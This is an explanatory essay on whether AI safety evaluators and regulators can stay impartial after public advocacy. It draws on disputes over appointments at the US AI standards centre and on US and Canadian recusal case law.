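# Impartiality and public advocacy: what AI safety evaluators and regulators may say about questions they will decide

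## Who judges AI systems, and why do their public views matter?

The public relies on the organisations that test, audit, advise on or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to treat AI companies evenly and follow the evidence. Many people who work in these organisations have said publicly how dangerous they think AI is, whether governments should slow it down, or which companies behave badly. Some engage in policy advocacy, which means publicly urging a government, a company or the public to adopt a particular policy. Critics argue that people who have taken a side cannot judge fairly afterwards, or at least that nobody on the other side will believe their judgment. On the other hand, few people understand the most advanced ("frontier") models well enough to test them, and most of those who do formed their views long ago. The strength of each argument depends on what the person decides, and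 most staff of the government testing institutes make no binding decisions.

### Findings, advice, rules and orders

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, reports its findings to policymakers, and funds outside research. The institute is an evaluator, meaning a body that tests AI systems and reports findings but has no power to order anything. It also does not certify models. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the science is too new for such tests to support confident assurances that a system is safe. The institute has influence in other ways. For example, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the technical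 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models both list vulnerabilities that the institute found.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its staff test models under voluntary agreements with the developers and support the writing of standards. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen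 to them. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about the reports. The stop was not total, since in August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quoted a July assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the centre had made jointly with the UK institute.

Officials with less technical knowledge than the centre's staff make the binding decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre's director was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do, and its staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the outcome came from a contest for influence among presidential advisers, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders, and the evaluations had little to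 do with it.

The European Union's AI Office combines the two more closely. It sits inside the European Commission and enforces the parts of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, that apply to developers of general-purpose models. An official's opinion of a company's conduct can influence a decision to demand documents or impose a fine. Under the Act, a rule applies to every developer of a certain kind from a set date, while an order or a fine applies to one named company.

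Outside government, non-profit evaluators also issue findings, and they generally depend on developers for access. One of them, the Californian group METR, measures what frontier models can do on their own. Auditors have a narrower job, which is to check a company's claims or practices against a standard. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The US centre would be in charge of licensing. Staff who now only report findings would then decide who may work as an auditor, and opinions that do no harm in their current role might become a real problem.

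Ministers and presidents may ignore what advisory panels tell them. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI until early 2026, left that post to join the council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Transformer associates Sacks with an industry-friendly line on AI policy. Evidently, not all outspoken people in advisory seats fear AI.

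Evaluators' opinions matter because much of their work depends on judgment, as the UK institute's description of its own methods shows. Staff first choose which risks to look for, generally preferring those with the greatest potential for harm. They then run automated tests, which take a few days. If the results look concerning or surprising, specialists try new lines of attack by hand, and in serious cases they spend several weeks on expert probing and studies with human volunteers. At each stage, staff must also decide how hard to push the model to show what it can do (which they call elicitation), and they push harder where they think the risk is greater.

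An evaluator who expects danger will therefore tend to look for longer and find more than a sceptic, even if both report truthfully. The institute wants to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, so that nobody can choose the threshold after seeing the results, but it described this as a long-term ambition, not its current practice. It also says that outside evaluations get their legitimacy from independence and the absence of conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". A body that cannot give orders has an effect only if people believe it, so a reputation for taking sides could greatly reduce its influence even if its tests were perfect.

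### Four complaints that sound alike

"Biased" is the usual word for what people object to in an evaluator or a regulator, and it covers at least four different things.

Prejudgment means deciding a question before hearing the evidence and arguments on it. An official can be accused of prejudgment if they announce that a certain model must come off the market and then preside over the inquiry into whether it should. A general belief that AI is dangerous does not obviously amount to prejudgment, because it leaves most particular questions open.

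A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake in the outcome, as distinct from an opinion about it. The clearest example is owning shares in a developer, which is a conflict even if the owner has no views on AI and has never spoken publicly about it. Selling the shares removes the conflict, but people can't dispose of an opinion that way.

Partisan activity is acting for or against a political party or candidate. A tester who campaigns for a Senate candidate at weekends may lead the next government, perhaps of the other party, to doubt whether it can trust its own staff, even though the tester has not prejudged any model and has no stake in any company.

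The last complaint is about association, such as belonging to a movement or having worked for a company. It is the weakest of the four as evidence because it relies on inferring people's probable opinions or loyalties from their associations. Sometimes the inference is sound. A former employee may still own shares in the old firm or hope to go back, but then the objection is a conflict of interest, and the shares or the job offer should be checked. Disqualifying people for past employment alone would rule out a large part of the field. The UK institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind, and its chair and its director have both been technology investors. The institute lists all these backgrounds on its website as qualifications.

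### Three meanings of impartiality

People who make such complaints assume that everyone knows what impartiality is. The U.S. Supreme Court (2002) had to work out what it means in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White*. Minnesota elected its judges but forbade candidates to announce their views on disputed legal or political issues, a ban known as the announce clause. The state defended the ban as a way to keep its courts impartial and looking impartial. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, said that neither the state's briefs nor the codes of judicial conduct defined the word, and he set out three possible meanings.

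Impartiality traditionally means a lack of bias for or against either party. A judge who is impartial in this sense applies the law to every litigant in the same way, and the older cases mostly involve judges who had money at stake or a personal history with the defendant. The announce clause did very little for this kind of impartiality, because it restricted speech about issues, not parties. Someone who argues for a position the judge has publicly rejected will probably lose, but so would anyone else who argued for it.

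Impartiality might also mean having no preconception about the law. The Court thought this neither possible nor desirable in a judge. It quoted an earlier opinion in which William Rehnquist wrote that a justice whose mind was a blank slate on constitutional questions would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias".

Impartiality might also mean openness to persuasion. The judge may arrive with a view but must be willing to consider arguments against it, so that each litigant has some chance of winning the point, though not necessarily an equal one. The Court said this openness might well be desirable, but it did not decide whether a state could restrict speech to protect it, because it did not believe Minnesota had been trying to. Minnesota's rule applied only during the campaign. A candidate could state an opinion the day before entering the race and repeat it after winning, until a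 case on the subject was pending.

The dissenters had a stronger argument than the majority allowed. Justice John Paul Stevens argued that judges will be reluctant to contradict what they told the voters. The majority accepted that this might be plausible for promises, which Minnesota banned separately, but doubted that a mere statement of opinion binds a judge more than the judge's own past rulings do. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that a judge who may lose the seat and its salary by abandoning an announced view has a financial interest in sticking to it. The majority replied that elected judges face angry voters whatever they have announced. That is true, but announcing a view may still add to the pressure. If Ginsburg was right, a publicly stated opinion can later become a conflict of interest. An AI evaluator whose donors or admirers expect a certain line on risk, or who hopes for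 a job at a developer, is in a somewhat similar position.

*White* applied the strictest test in American constitutional law to a ban on election speech, so its distinctions carry over to testers and regulators, with some adjustment, but its result does not. Judges' preconceptions in *White* are about what the law means, while an evaluator's are mostly about facts, such as whether a model could help a novice break into a network. Rehnquist's remark seems to apply here too, because expertise also brings expectations about facts, and a tester with no idea what to expect from a frontier model is probably not a good tester. But a test can prove a factual expectation wrong, so openness to persuasion matters more for evaluators than for the judges in *White*. Issues are also harder to separate from parties, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas thousands of litigants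 may raise the same point of law. Someone who says that no company should release a model with a certain hacking ability, when only one company has such a model, is in effect talking about that company.

### Two disputed appointments

Two disputes over appointments at the US centre show how quickly the complaints get mixed together. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work (making models act as their makers intend) at OpenAI. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and to longtermism, an offshoot that prioritizes the long-term future of humanity. They feared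 that these ties could compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity".

VentureBeat's report rested on two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", and it did not say whether they worked at NIST. A later news report, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, treated the staff opposition as rumour. It is therefore uncertain how many people objected, and how strongly. The Commerce Secretary named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He still held the post in July 2026, under a different president and after two changes of director.

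The complaint was about Christiano's membership of the effective altruism movement. VentureBeat cited no statement in which he had prejudged a matter before the institute, and no financial stake. A more serious worry was that a head of AI safety has a say in what the institute measures, so a strong prior view about which risks matter could shape its work without distorting any result. Critics of effective altruism say that its concern with a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as biased systems, misinformation and ordinary security flaws. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that President Biden's executive order on AI had instructed the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other things, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for those tasks. The president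 had therefore largely set the institute's priorities. Kaushik still understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since they were used to highly grounded measurement and now had to build tests for hypothetical risks.

The second dispute, in April 2026, had the opposite outcome. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was to lead the centre, but the plan changed within days. Accounts differ on what happened. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction, which did little to explain the decision. An earlier version of the article, since corrected, said that Burns would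 leave the centre.

The other account comes from the Washington Post, as reported in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In this version, Burns was already director and had to resign once the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Later reports mostly follow this version. Transformer and Khanna both put the removal four days into Burns's tenure, and Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary for the specific reason. Khanna's letter cites the Post, though, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Fall led CAISI for three months, and Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary.

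If the Post's version is right, the only objection to Burns was having worked at Anthropic. None of these accounts mentions anything Burns had said in public about AI policy. It would have been fair to raise a conflict of interest, since the centre tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and Burns had been at Anthropic since December 2024. But the reported problem was the government's own quarrel with the company. In terms of *White*, that is a worry about bias between parties, and it applies at least as much to those who removed Burns. Removing a former Anthropic employee does not obviously make the centre fairer to Anthropic when the administration behind the removal is at odds with the company.

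### From explaining a finding to condemning a company

Neither dispute was about a particular public statement. When a dispute is about one, the kind of statement matters a good deal, and the kinds form a rough scale.

The mildest kind of public statement explains a finding. When the UK and US testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations, their report reflected badly on a named product, but it described a result that others could check. Stating a risk estimate goes further. A tester who gives the odds of an AI catastrophe is reporting a belief that draws on much more than any one test, and listeners may reasonably wonder how that belief will affect the next test.

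Urging a policy means saying what somebody should do, rather than what is true. The UK institute expressed a mild policy opinion when it wrote that governments have a significant role to play in setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A public statement of October 2025 went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A tester who signs such a statement has taken a position on what legislators should do, though not on the result of any test.

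Condemning a named company is the most extreme form of public advocacy. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signing it raises the question of bias against a particular party more directly than a general call for regulation does, if the signer will later test, audit or fine Anthropic. Signers also commit to somebody else's wording and cannot add the qualifications that an evaluator would put into a report.

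Senior government officials make the same kinds of statements. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US centre in 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security (quoted by Mitchell). His department said in a statement, reprinted by Texas Border Business, that the centre would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is policy advocacy, and the same department later issued the order against Mythos and Fable. A limit on advocacy that covered only the centre's testers would leave out the officials whose decisions bind companies.

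## When do public statements disqualify a US official?

American courts rarely disqualify an official for voicing opinions about policy. They are much stricter with officials who talk publicly about a particular case they have yet to decide. Recusal means that an official steps aside from a matter or a court removes the official from it. Most of the law on recusal in government agencies comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which entitles people to a fair procedure before the government acts against them.

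The standard of fairness depends on the kind of decision. In adjudication, an agency decides how the law applies to a named party, such as whether a company's advertisements deceived its customers. In rulemaking, it makes general rules for the future. Between 1941 and 1979, the courts developed a strict test for adjudication and a lenient one for rulemaking, mostly in disputes about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, which has five members, can write rules against unfair business practices and can also order a single company to stop using one.

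### Officials with strong views

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Morgan* (1941) began with a 1933 order by the Secretary of Agriculture that cut the fees market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, and for more than four years a court held the difference between the old and new fees, which came to over half a million dollars. In 1938 the Supreme Court threw out the order because of procedural flaws. The Secretary assumed that the agencies would now get the money, and he attacked the ruling in a letter to the New York Times, writing that the money "rightfully" belonged to farmers. He then reopened the proceedings to settle what the fees should have been. The agencies asked him to step aside, and he refused.

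Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, thought the Secretary was entitled to stay. Expressing strong views on the issues did not make him unfit to decide them, any more than hearing the case three times had made the lower-court judges unfit. Cabinet officers who decide cases are not "flabby creatures any more than judges are", Frankfurter wrote, and courts should assume they can judge a dispute fairly on its own facts. It probably helped the Secretary that he had no substitute. As he pointed out, the agencies wanted him off the case while arguing that nobody else had the legal power to set the fees.

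The Court added that the agencies should never have been allowed to question the Secretary in court about how he reached his decision. This protects officials from harassment, but challengers must then usually prove prejudgment from what an official has said or written. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that the Secretary had set exactly the same fees as in 1933 and kept nearly every cost figure, to the fourth decimal place, although conditions in the business had changed. Roberts did not attribute this to the letter. The same figures could have come from a closed mind or from a Secretary who looked again and still believed they were right.

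Seven years later the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948). The FTC had accused the cement industry of using a shared freight formula to keep prices identical in every town. Some or all of the commissioners had told Congress and the President, long before the FTC brought the case, that they considered this equivalent to illegal price-fixing. Marquette, one of the cement companies, asked the entire Commission to disqualify itself. The Court assumed that every commissioner had held this opinion and still let them all decide the case.

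The Court reasoned that the members had formed their opinion in their own investigations, before the companies had a chance to answer. Their minds were not necessarily "irrevocably closed", and at the hearing the companies could call witnesses, cross-examine the other side's and argue that the practice was lawful. Congress had also ordered the Commission to study industries and report on them, and had provided no substitute members. If reporting an opinion disqualified the members, the Commission could not act against the practices it had investigated, and experience would be "a handicap, instead of an advantage". The Court contrasted the members' situation with an earlier case, in which the Constitution barred a judge from trying a defendant he had a direct financial interest in convicting.

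*Cement Institute* was an adjudication, so officials may judge even named companies after publicly stating an opinion about what those companies do. The decision helps AI regulators who have written reports on dangerous practices before enforcing the law.

### Talking about a pending case

Paul Rand Dixon, who became chairman of the FTC in March 1961, twice exceeded the limit. The FTC had been pursuing Texaco and the tyre maker B. F. Goodrich since 1956. It alleged that Texaco, in return for a commission, pressed its petrol stations to buy Goodrich tyres, batteries and accessories. In July 1961, while the case was before a hearing examiner (an official who takes evidence and proposes a decision), Dixon gave a speech in Denver to an association of petrol retailers. He told them they knew the practices that plagued them, including these commissions, and knew the companies, and he listed ten,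 including Texaco and Goodrich. He promised the Commission would step up its efforts on the retailers' behalf as far as its funds allowed. In 1963 Dixon took part in the Commission's order against both companies.

In *Texaco, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1964), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, set the order aside. It held that a disinterested reader of the speech could hardly fail to conclude that Dixon had partly decided the case in advance, so his participation violated due process. It also found too little evidence for the order. The Supreme Court later took up the case, but nobody asked it to review Dixon's disqualification. According to the summary of *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco, Inc.* (1965), the Court sent the case back to the Commission to continue without him. By then the complaint was more than nine years old.

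Dixon's second speech was less direct. The FTC had charged the Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools with deceptive advertising, including claims that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. According to Quimbee's *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a summary of the 1970 decision, the hearing examiner listened to 52 witnesses over 16 days and rejected the charges in a 93-page decision. The FTC's lawyers appealed to the five commissioners. While the appeal was pending, Dixon spoke to a newspaper association and asked its members what they thought of running advertisements that promised a college education in five weeks, or a job as an airline hostess after "attending a charm school". He added that advertising managers could "smell deception when the odor is strong enough". Six months later the Commission, with Dixon voting,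 overruled the examiner and found against the school.

Dixon had not named Cinderella, but the D.C. Circuit thought the reference was clear enough to make the outcome look predetermined. It overturned the order and set what became the disinterested-observer standard. An official cannot decide a particular case if a neutral outsider might think the official had already judged both its facts and its law "in some measure", which is a low bar. Challengers need to show only apparent bias, meaning the appearance of partiality to a fair-minded, informed observer, and not what the official actually thought.

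The standard still leaves officials considerable freedom to speak. Hogan, in *FTC Rulemaking* (1981), notes that commissioners could still express views about law and policy, and that the agency could issue factual press releases about suspected violations. Dixon was faulted for speaking about the facts of cases that would come before him. The penalty was severe, though, because one member's speech undid the whole Commission's work.

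### Investigating first and judging later

Officials also form opinions by doing their jobs. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned to hold a hearing on the same conduct. The doctor sued, arguing that the board had already made up its mind. The Supreme Court held that investigating a case does not by itself disqualify a board from judging it. The Court allowed exceptions where, on the particular facts, "the risk of unfairness is intolerably high".

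In *Hortonville Joint School District v. Hortonville Education Association* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a school board's dismissal of teachers who had gone on strike illegally while negotiating a contract with the board. The Court found that board members had no financial or personal stake in the outcome, and that taking a public position on a related policy issue did not disqualify them unless someone showed they could not judge this dispute fairly. The Court also did not want to take control of local policy away from the body responsible for it.

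Changing jobs in the middle of a case can put an official at greater risk of disqualification. In 1962 the D.C. Circuit halted a Securities and Exchange Commission proceeding because one of the commissioners had earlier worked on the investigation as a staff member. The next year, the court refused to extend that ruling to a commissioner who had only headed a division responsible for the matter. If someone who had tested a company's AI model for the government later joined the body deciding whether to penalise the company over it, these rulings might matter more than anything the tester had said in public.

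### Pertschuk and children's advertising

All of these cases were about particular parties. In the late 1970s the courts had to decide whether the same limits applied to an official making a general rule. Michael Pertschuk, who became chairman of the FTC in 1977, thought that television advertising took advantage of young children, and he often said so in public. On NBC's Today show in October 1977 he said he doubted whether any television advertising should target children of three to five. When the interviewer asked whether he wanted to ban children's advertising altogether, he replied "Not necessarily", but he went on to talk about "the evils we see" in it.

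In November he gave a speech in Boston to Action for Children's Television, a campaign group that wanted the FTC to limit advertising of sugary products. He accused advertisers of exploiting a child's trust "as a weakness for their gain". He spoke of the "moral myopia" of children's advertising and asked why it was not unfair and therefore unlawful. But he also told the audience that the Commission had to be "rigorous and open-minded". Newsweek quoted him as saying he was "committed to taking action".

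He was blunter in his letters. The day after the speech he told one correspondent that he was preparing the legal ground for a "fundamental assault" on television advertising aimed at young children, and joked to another about having been "shooting my mouth off for three months". In a letter to the head of the Food and Drug Administration, he outlined an argument that started from the premise that children's advertising was "inherently unfair". The FTC would then have to prove only that the health effects of sugar were in serious dispute, not that sugary cereals harmed children. He called this "a much lower burden of proof".

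The Commission published its proposal in April 1978. It would have banned all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. For older children, it would have banned advertising of the sugary foods that posed the most serious risks to teeth, and made advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health or nutrition messages. Four trade associations asked Pertschuk to recuse himself. He declined, the other commissioners backed him, and the associations went to court, where Kellogg joined them. Some of the letters became public only through freedom of information requests.

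In *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with the advertisers and barred Pertschuk from taking any further part in the rulemaking. He called the rulemaking a "hybrid" of legislation and adjudication, because Congress had required the FTC to allow some cross-examination on disputed facts and a court could strike down the final rule if the record lacked substantial evidence for it. He therefore applied the disinterested-observer standard. Gesell objected to Pertschuk's flat statements of disputed fact, emotional and derogatory language, and efforts to spread settled views. He did not hold against Pertschuk anything said at the meeting where the Commission voted to begin the rulemaking, because the law required the Commission to explain why it was proposing a rule.

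### Why rulemakers got a looser test

In *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit reversed Gesell by two votes to one. Judge Edward Tamm, who had also written the Cinderella opinion, announced what became the closed-mind standard. A court may disqualify a rulemaker only on a clear and convincing showing of "an unalterably closed mind on matters critical to the disposition of the proceeding". "Clear and convincing" is a heavier burden than the one in most civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A closed mind on a side issue is not enough to disqualify a rulemaker, and neither is a strong opinion that evidence might still change.

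Tamm's main reason was that the two kinds of decision rely on different kinds of fact. An agency judging a company has to find out who did what, when and with what motive, which lawyers call adjudicative facts. When it writes a rule, it relies on legislative facts, such as whether small children generally understand what an advertisement is for. Legislative facts are broad, often involve prediction and are hard to separate from policy, so an official who could not state a view about them could hardly discuss policy at all.

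He also pointed out that Congress had delegated the job to the FTC. If Congress had passed the same restrictions itself, nobody could have sued on the ground that a senator had prejudged the issue. In Tamm's view, the extra hearings that Gesell relied on did not turn the FTC into a court, because they still served to produce a general policy for a whole industry. Congress had deliberately avoided full trial procedure, which can be very slow. An official who advised Congress on the law described a Food and Drug Administration hearing that produced over 7,700 pages of transcript on whether peanut butter should be 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts.

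Judge Harold Leventhal agreed, adding that a judge can start a case knowing nothing about it, but an agency should not propose a rule unless it already suspects a problem. He wrote that presidents appoint regulators expecting them to want to enforce the law vigorously. He also thought courts should usually wait for a final rule before hearing complaints of bias, because the proceedings might show whether an official's earlier remarks had mattered. Under this approach, an industry could still challenge the final rule, but it could not use an early lawsuit to remove a regulator it disliked.

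The majority then read Pertschuk's statements as "discussion, and perhaps advocacy" of a legal theory. Nearly all came before the formal proposal, when Tamm thought a regulator could best try out ideas on the public. None concerned a particular advertiser, and Pertschuk remained free to change his mind after hearing from the industry. The court seems too generous to some of the letters, but the one to the Food and Drug Administration is ambiguous. In it, Pertschuk introduced the claim that children's advertising was inherently unfair as a step in "our logical process", which fits Tamm's reading. But he also described a "conviction" that evils flowed from such advertising, which is stronger than a working assumption.

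The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1980, according to Hogan.

### Objections to the closed-mind standard

Judge George MacKinnon dissented, complaining that the majority had put biased officials behind a fence that was "horse high, pig tight and bull strong". He argued that in many cases nobody could prove an official's mind was unalterably closed, even if the official had decided in advance. This is a serious objection, especially since *Morgan* largely prevents challengers from questioning officials about their reasoning. MacKinnon thought Pertschuk failed even the majority's test. He wrote that an FTC notice that accurately reflected its chairman's views would have announced an assault on children's advertising and invited public comment only on how much of it to prohibit.

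MacKinnon would have used a different test, requiring a challenger to show, on the balance of probabilities, that an official could not take part fairly because of substantial bias or prejudgment on any critical fact. Officials could still express opinions on policy. He objected to a regulator spending months campaigning on the factual questions that a hearing is supposed to answer.

MacKinnon also attacked the comparison with Congress. A biased legislator is one of 535, has to face the voters, and needs the agreement of the other chamber and usually the President to pass a law. The FTC has five unelected members, and Congress provided for hearings and judicial review partly to make up for that. Treating commissioners like legislators, he argued, would create a "five man Federal Trade Congress". Tamm answered that commissioners owe their positions to the President and the Senate, so a court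 that removes them for their views is interfering in politics. This does not fully meet MacKinnon's point, because an appointment does not show the public that a commissioner will listen to the evidence at a later hearing.

Both judges had some support from Antonin Scalia, then a law professor. In a 1978 article that MacKinnon quoted, Scalia said it was hard to recall "so vigorous an expression of prejudgement in a pending proceeding". MacKinnon took this as agreement that Pertschuk should be disqualified. But Scalia also wrote that such remarks had never been thought disqualifying in ordinary informal rulemaking. The FTC's unusual procedures made the case difficult, and he thought the answer should depend on what Congress had intended by them. His remarks do not make a general case for stricter limits on rulemakers.

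Rabkin, in *Rulemaking, Bias, and the Dues of Due Process at the FTC* (1979), criticised Gesell's ruling from the opposite direction while the appeal was pending. He accepted that Pertschuk had "something less than an open mind", but saw no reason to expect a rulemaker to behave like a judge. Regulators make speeches to test public reaction, to persuade companies to change without being forced to, and to win support from Congress. Making them sound impartial would only hide the politics and make it easier for Congress to avoid responsibility for what regulators did. Trucking companies had already used Gesell's ruling to sue the chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission over his support for deregulating their industry. Rabkin suspected that commissioners would learn to protect themselves by putting "alleged" in their speeches, in which case a strict test would mostly disqualify those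 who were careless with their wording.

Rabkin admitted that the distinction between the two kinds of proceeding is not always clear. The FTC could have brought a case against Kellogg alone that raised almost the same broad questions about children and sugar, and the stricter standard would have applied. He still thought it reasonable to worry more about prejudice when the government singles out one company, because a general rule affects more people and so more of them will organise to oppose it.

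MacKinnon's objection has more force when a rule depends on a measurable fact. Whether it is wrong to advertise to a four-year-old is largely a moral question, but researchers can test whether people can remove the safeguards from an AI model after downloading it. A regulator who has publicly committed to an answer about the safeguards may be less likely to look at a new result, and the closed-mind standard makes little allowance for this difference between moral and factual questions.

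### An official who opposes open weights

Suppose an official says in a speech that no company should ever release the weights of a frontier AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run and change the model, and the developer cannot take them back. The official's agency later proposes a general ban on releasing the weights of models above a certain capability level.

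Under the closed-mind standard, the official would almost certainly stay. The speech was about policy and the general risks of releasing weights, and it came before the proposal. People who say "never" in speeches sometimes accept exceptions later, so the word probably wouldn't show an unalterably closed mind. The rule would still count as rulemaking if it affected only three or four companies. The Supreme Court once treated a decision on railway charges as rulemaking because it applied to all railways, although dissenting justices warned that it could devastate a particular line.

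The official could lose this protection by announcing during the comment period that the ban would go through regardless of the comments. Tamm wrote that the hearings would be pointless if a commissioner had irrevocably decided on the rule before they finished, and such an announcement would give challengers nearly the best possible evidence of that. Under MacKinnon's test, the original speech might already be a problem if it treated as settled a fact the rule depended on, such as whether any safeguard can survive modification by users.

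Suppose instead that the law lets companies release weights if they get a licence, and the official has to decide whether a named applicant's model is safe enough. The same speech is now much more awkward, because the law allows for some models to qualify, and an official who believes that none ever should has apparently ruled out the application before reading it.

Even so, the speech alone might not disqualify the official. The official named nobody and spoke before the company applied, and the commissioners in *Cement Institute* were allowed to judge an industry whose central practice they had already called illegal. The company would reply that those commissioners could still have learned more about how the practice worked, but that its evidence could not change the mind of an official who had said "never". It would also rely on the disinterested-observer standard, although the D.C. Circuit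 developed that standard in cases with formal, trial-like hearings, and a court might apply a weaker one to a quick licensing decision made on paper. The result could depend on whether the official had since said anything to suggest they might grant a licence.

The timing and detail of a speech could decide whether the official is disqualified. If the official repeated the speech while only one company was known to have a licence application pending, the audience would know which company the official meant, much as Dixon's audience could recognise a school that promised airline jobs. If the official said that this company's model was too dangerous to release, the case would resemble *Texaco*. A court would probably set aside a refusal of the licence and make the agency decide again without the official, even if the model was too dangerous.

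## Where do other courts draw the line?

Courts in Canada, Britain, Australia and the European Union, like American courts, generally tolerate strong opinions more in an official who is making policy than in one who is judging a named party. But Canadian courts may switch to a stricter test partway through a single matter, and EU courts look closely even at experts who only give advice. Most of these courts judge apparent bias by how things would look to an imaginary member of the public, whom they assume to be more patient and better informed than most people.

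### A consumer advocate on a utilities board

Andy Wells was a well-known consumer advocate before he joined the board that regulates utilities in Newfoundland, Canada. In November 1988 the board ordered a public hearing into the Newfoundland Telephone Company's costs, including execut

ives' pay and pensions. The company could pass on to its customers any costs the board accepted. Wells told the press that he wanted the company "hauled in" to justify them, along with "all them fat cats with their big pensions". *Prejudicial Comments and the Law of Bias*, by the legal scholar Paul Daly on Administrative Law Matters, quotes him calling the pay packages "ludicrous" and "unconscionable" and saying that shareholders should bear the cost. He kept talking to reporters after the hearing began, telling them that the executives were clearly overpaid.

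The company objected to Wells, but the board decided it had no power to consider the complaint. Wells then voted with the majority to stop the company charging customers for some of the executives' pensions. A provincial court dismissed the company's appeal. In 1992, the Supreme Court of Canada declared the board's order void in *Newfoundland Telephone Company Limited v. Board of Commissioners of Public Utilities*.

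Extracts in Open Casebook's *Procedural Fairness* show that the Court placed public boards on a scale. At one end are boards that mainly decide disputes, whose members must avoid a reasonable apprehension of bias, much as judges must. Canadian courts ask whether an informed person, "viewing the matter realistically and practically" and having thought it through, would expect the official to decide unfairly. At the other end are boards of elected politicians, where a challenger must prove that a member has prejudged the matter so completely that arguing would be futile. The Court put policy-making boards near the elected end because a strict test might prevent them from doing the job the legislature gave them.

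Wells's board first investigated the company and then held a hearing, so the Court applied both tests. His early remarks passed the lenient one. The Court called his comment about fat cats a "colourful expression of an opinion", and thought that even his doubt that the expenses could be justified did not show a closed mind. He would have failed that test only if he had said that no evidence could change his position. But the strict test applied once the board set a date for the hearing, which opened on 19 December. Wells made one of his remarks on 13 November, three days after the board ordered the hearing, so it failed the strict test even though it passed the lenient one. His statements during and after the hearing made matters worse.

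Wells's mind probably did not close between the 10th and the 13th. The Court was protecting the company's confidence in the hearing by imposing what amounts to a quiet period, a set time before a decision in which those deciding do not comment on it. This helps outspoken regulators, who can know in advance when they have to stop, but it does little for a company that suspects the regulator made up their mind earlier.

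### Opinions that can still change

The lenient test came from *Old St. Boniface Residents Association Inc. v. Winnipeg (City) et al* (1990), a dispute about a city councillor. A developer wanted to build high-rises on land partly owned by the city of Winnipeg. The councillor keenly supported the scheme, took part in the city's discussions with the developer, and urged the finance committee to make the land available. The councillor then sat on the committee that recommended rezoning the land. Local residents sued, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them six to three.

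The majority thought that some prejudgment was part of a councillor's job. To win, the residents had to show that the councillor had reached a final opinion that nothing could dislodge, and speaking or voting for the scheme at an earlier stage did not prove that. The test is close to the American closed-mind standard but does not require clear and convincing proof. The Court was stricter about conflicts of interest. A councillor with a personal stake must step aside if a reasonably well-informed person would conclude that the stake might influence the decision.

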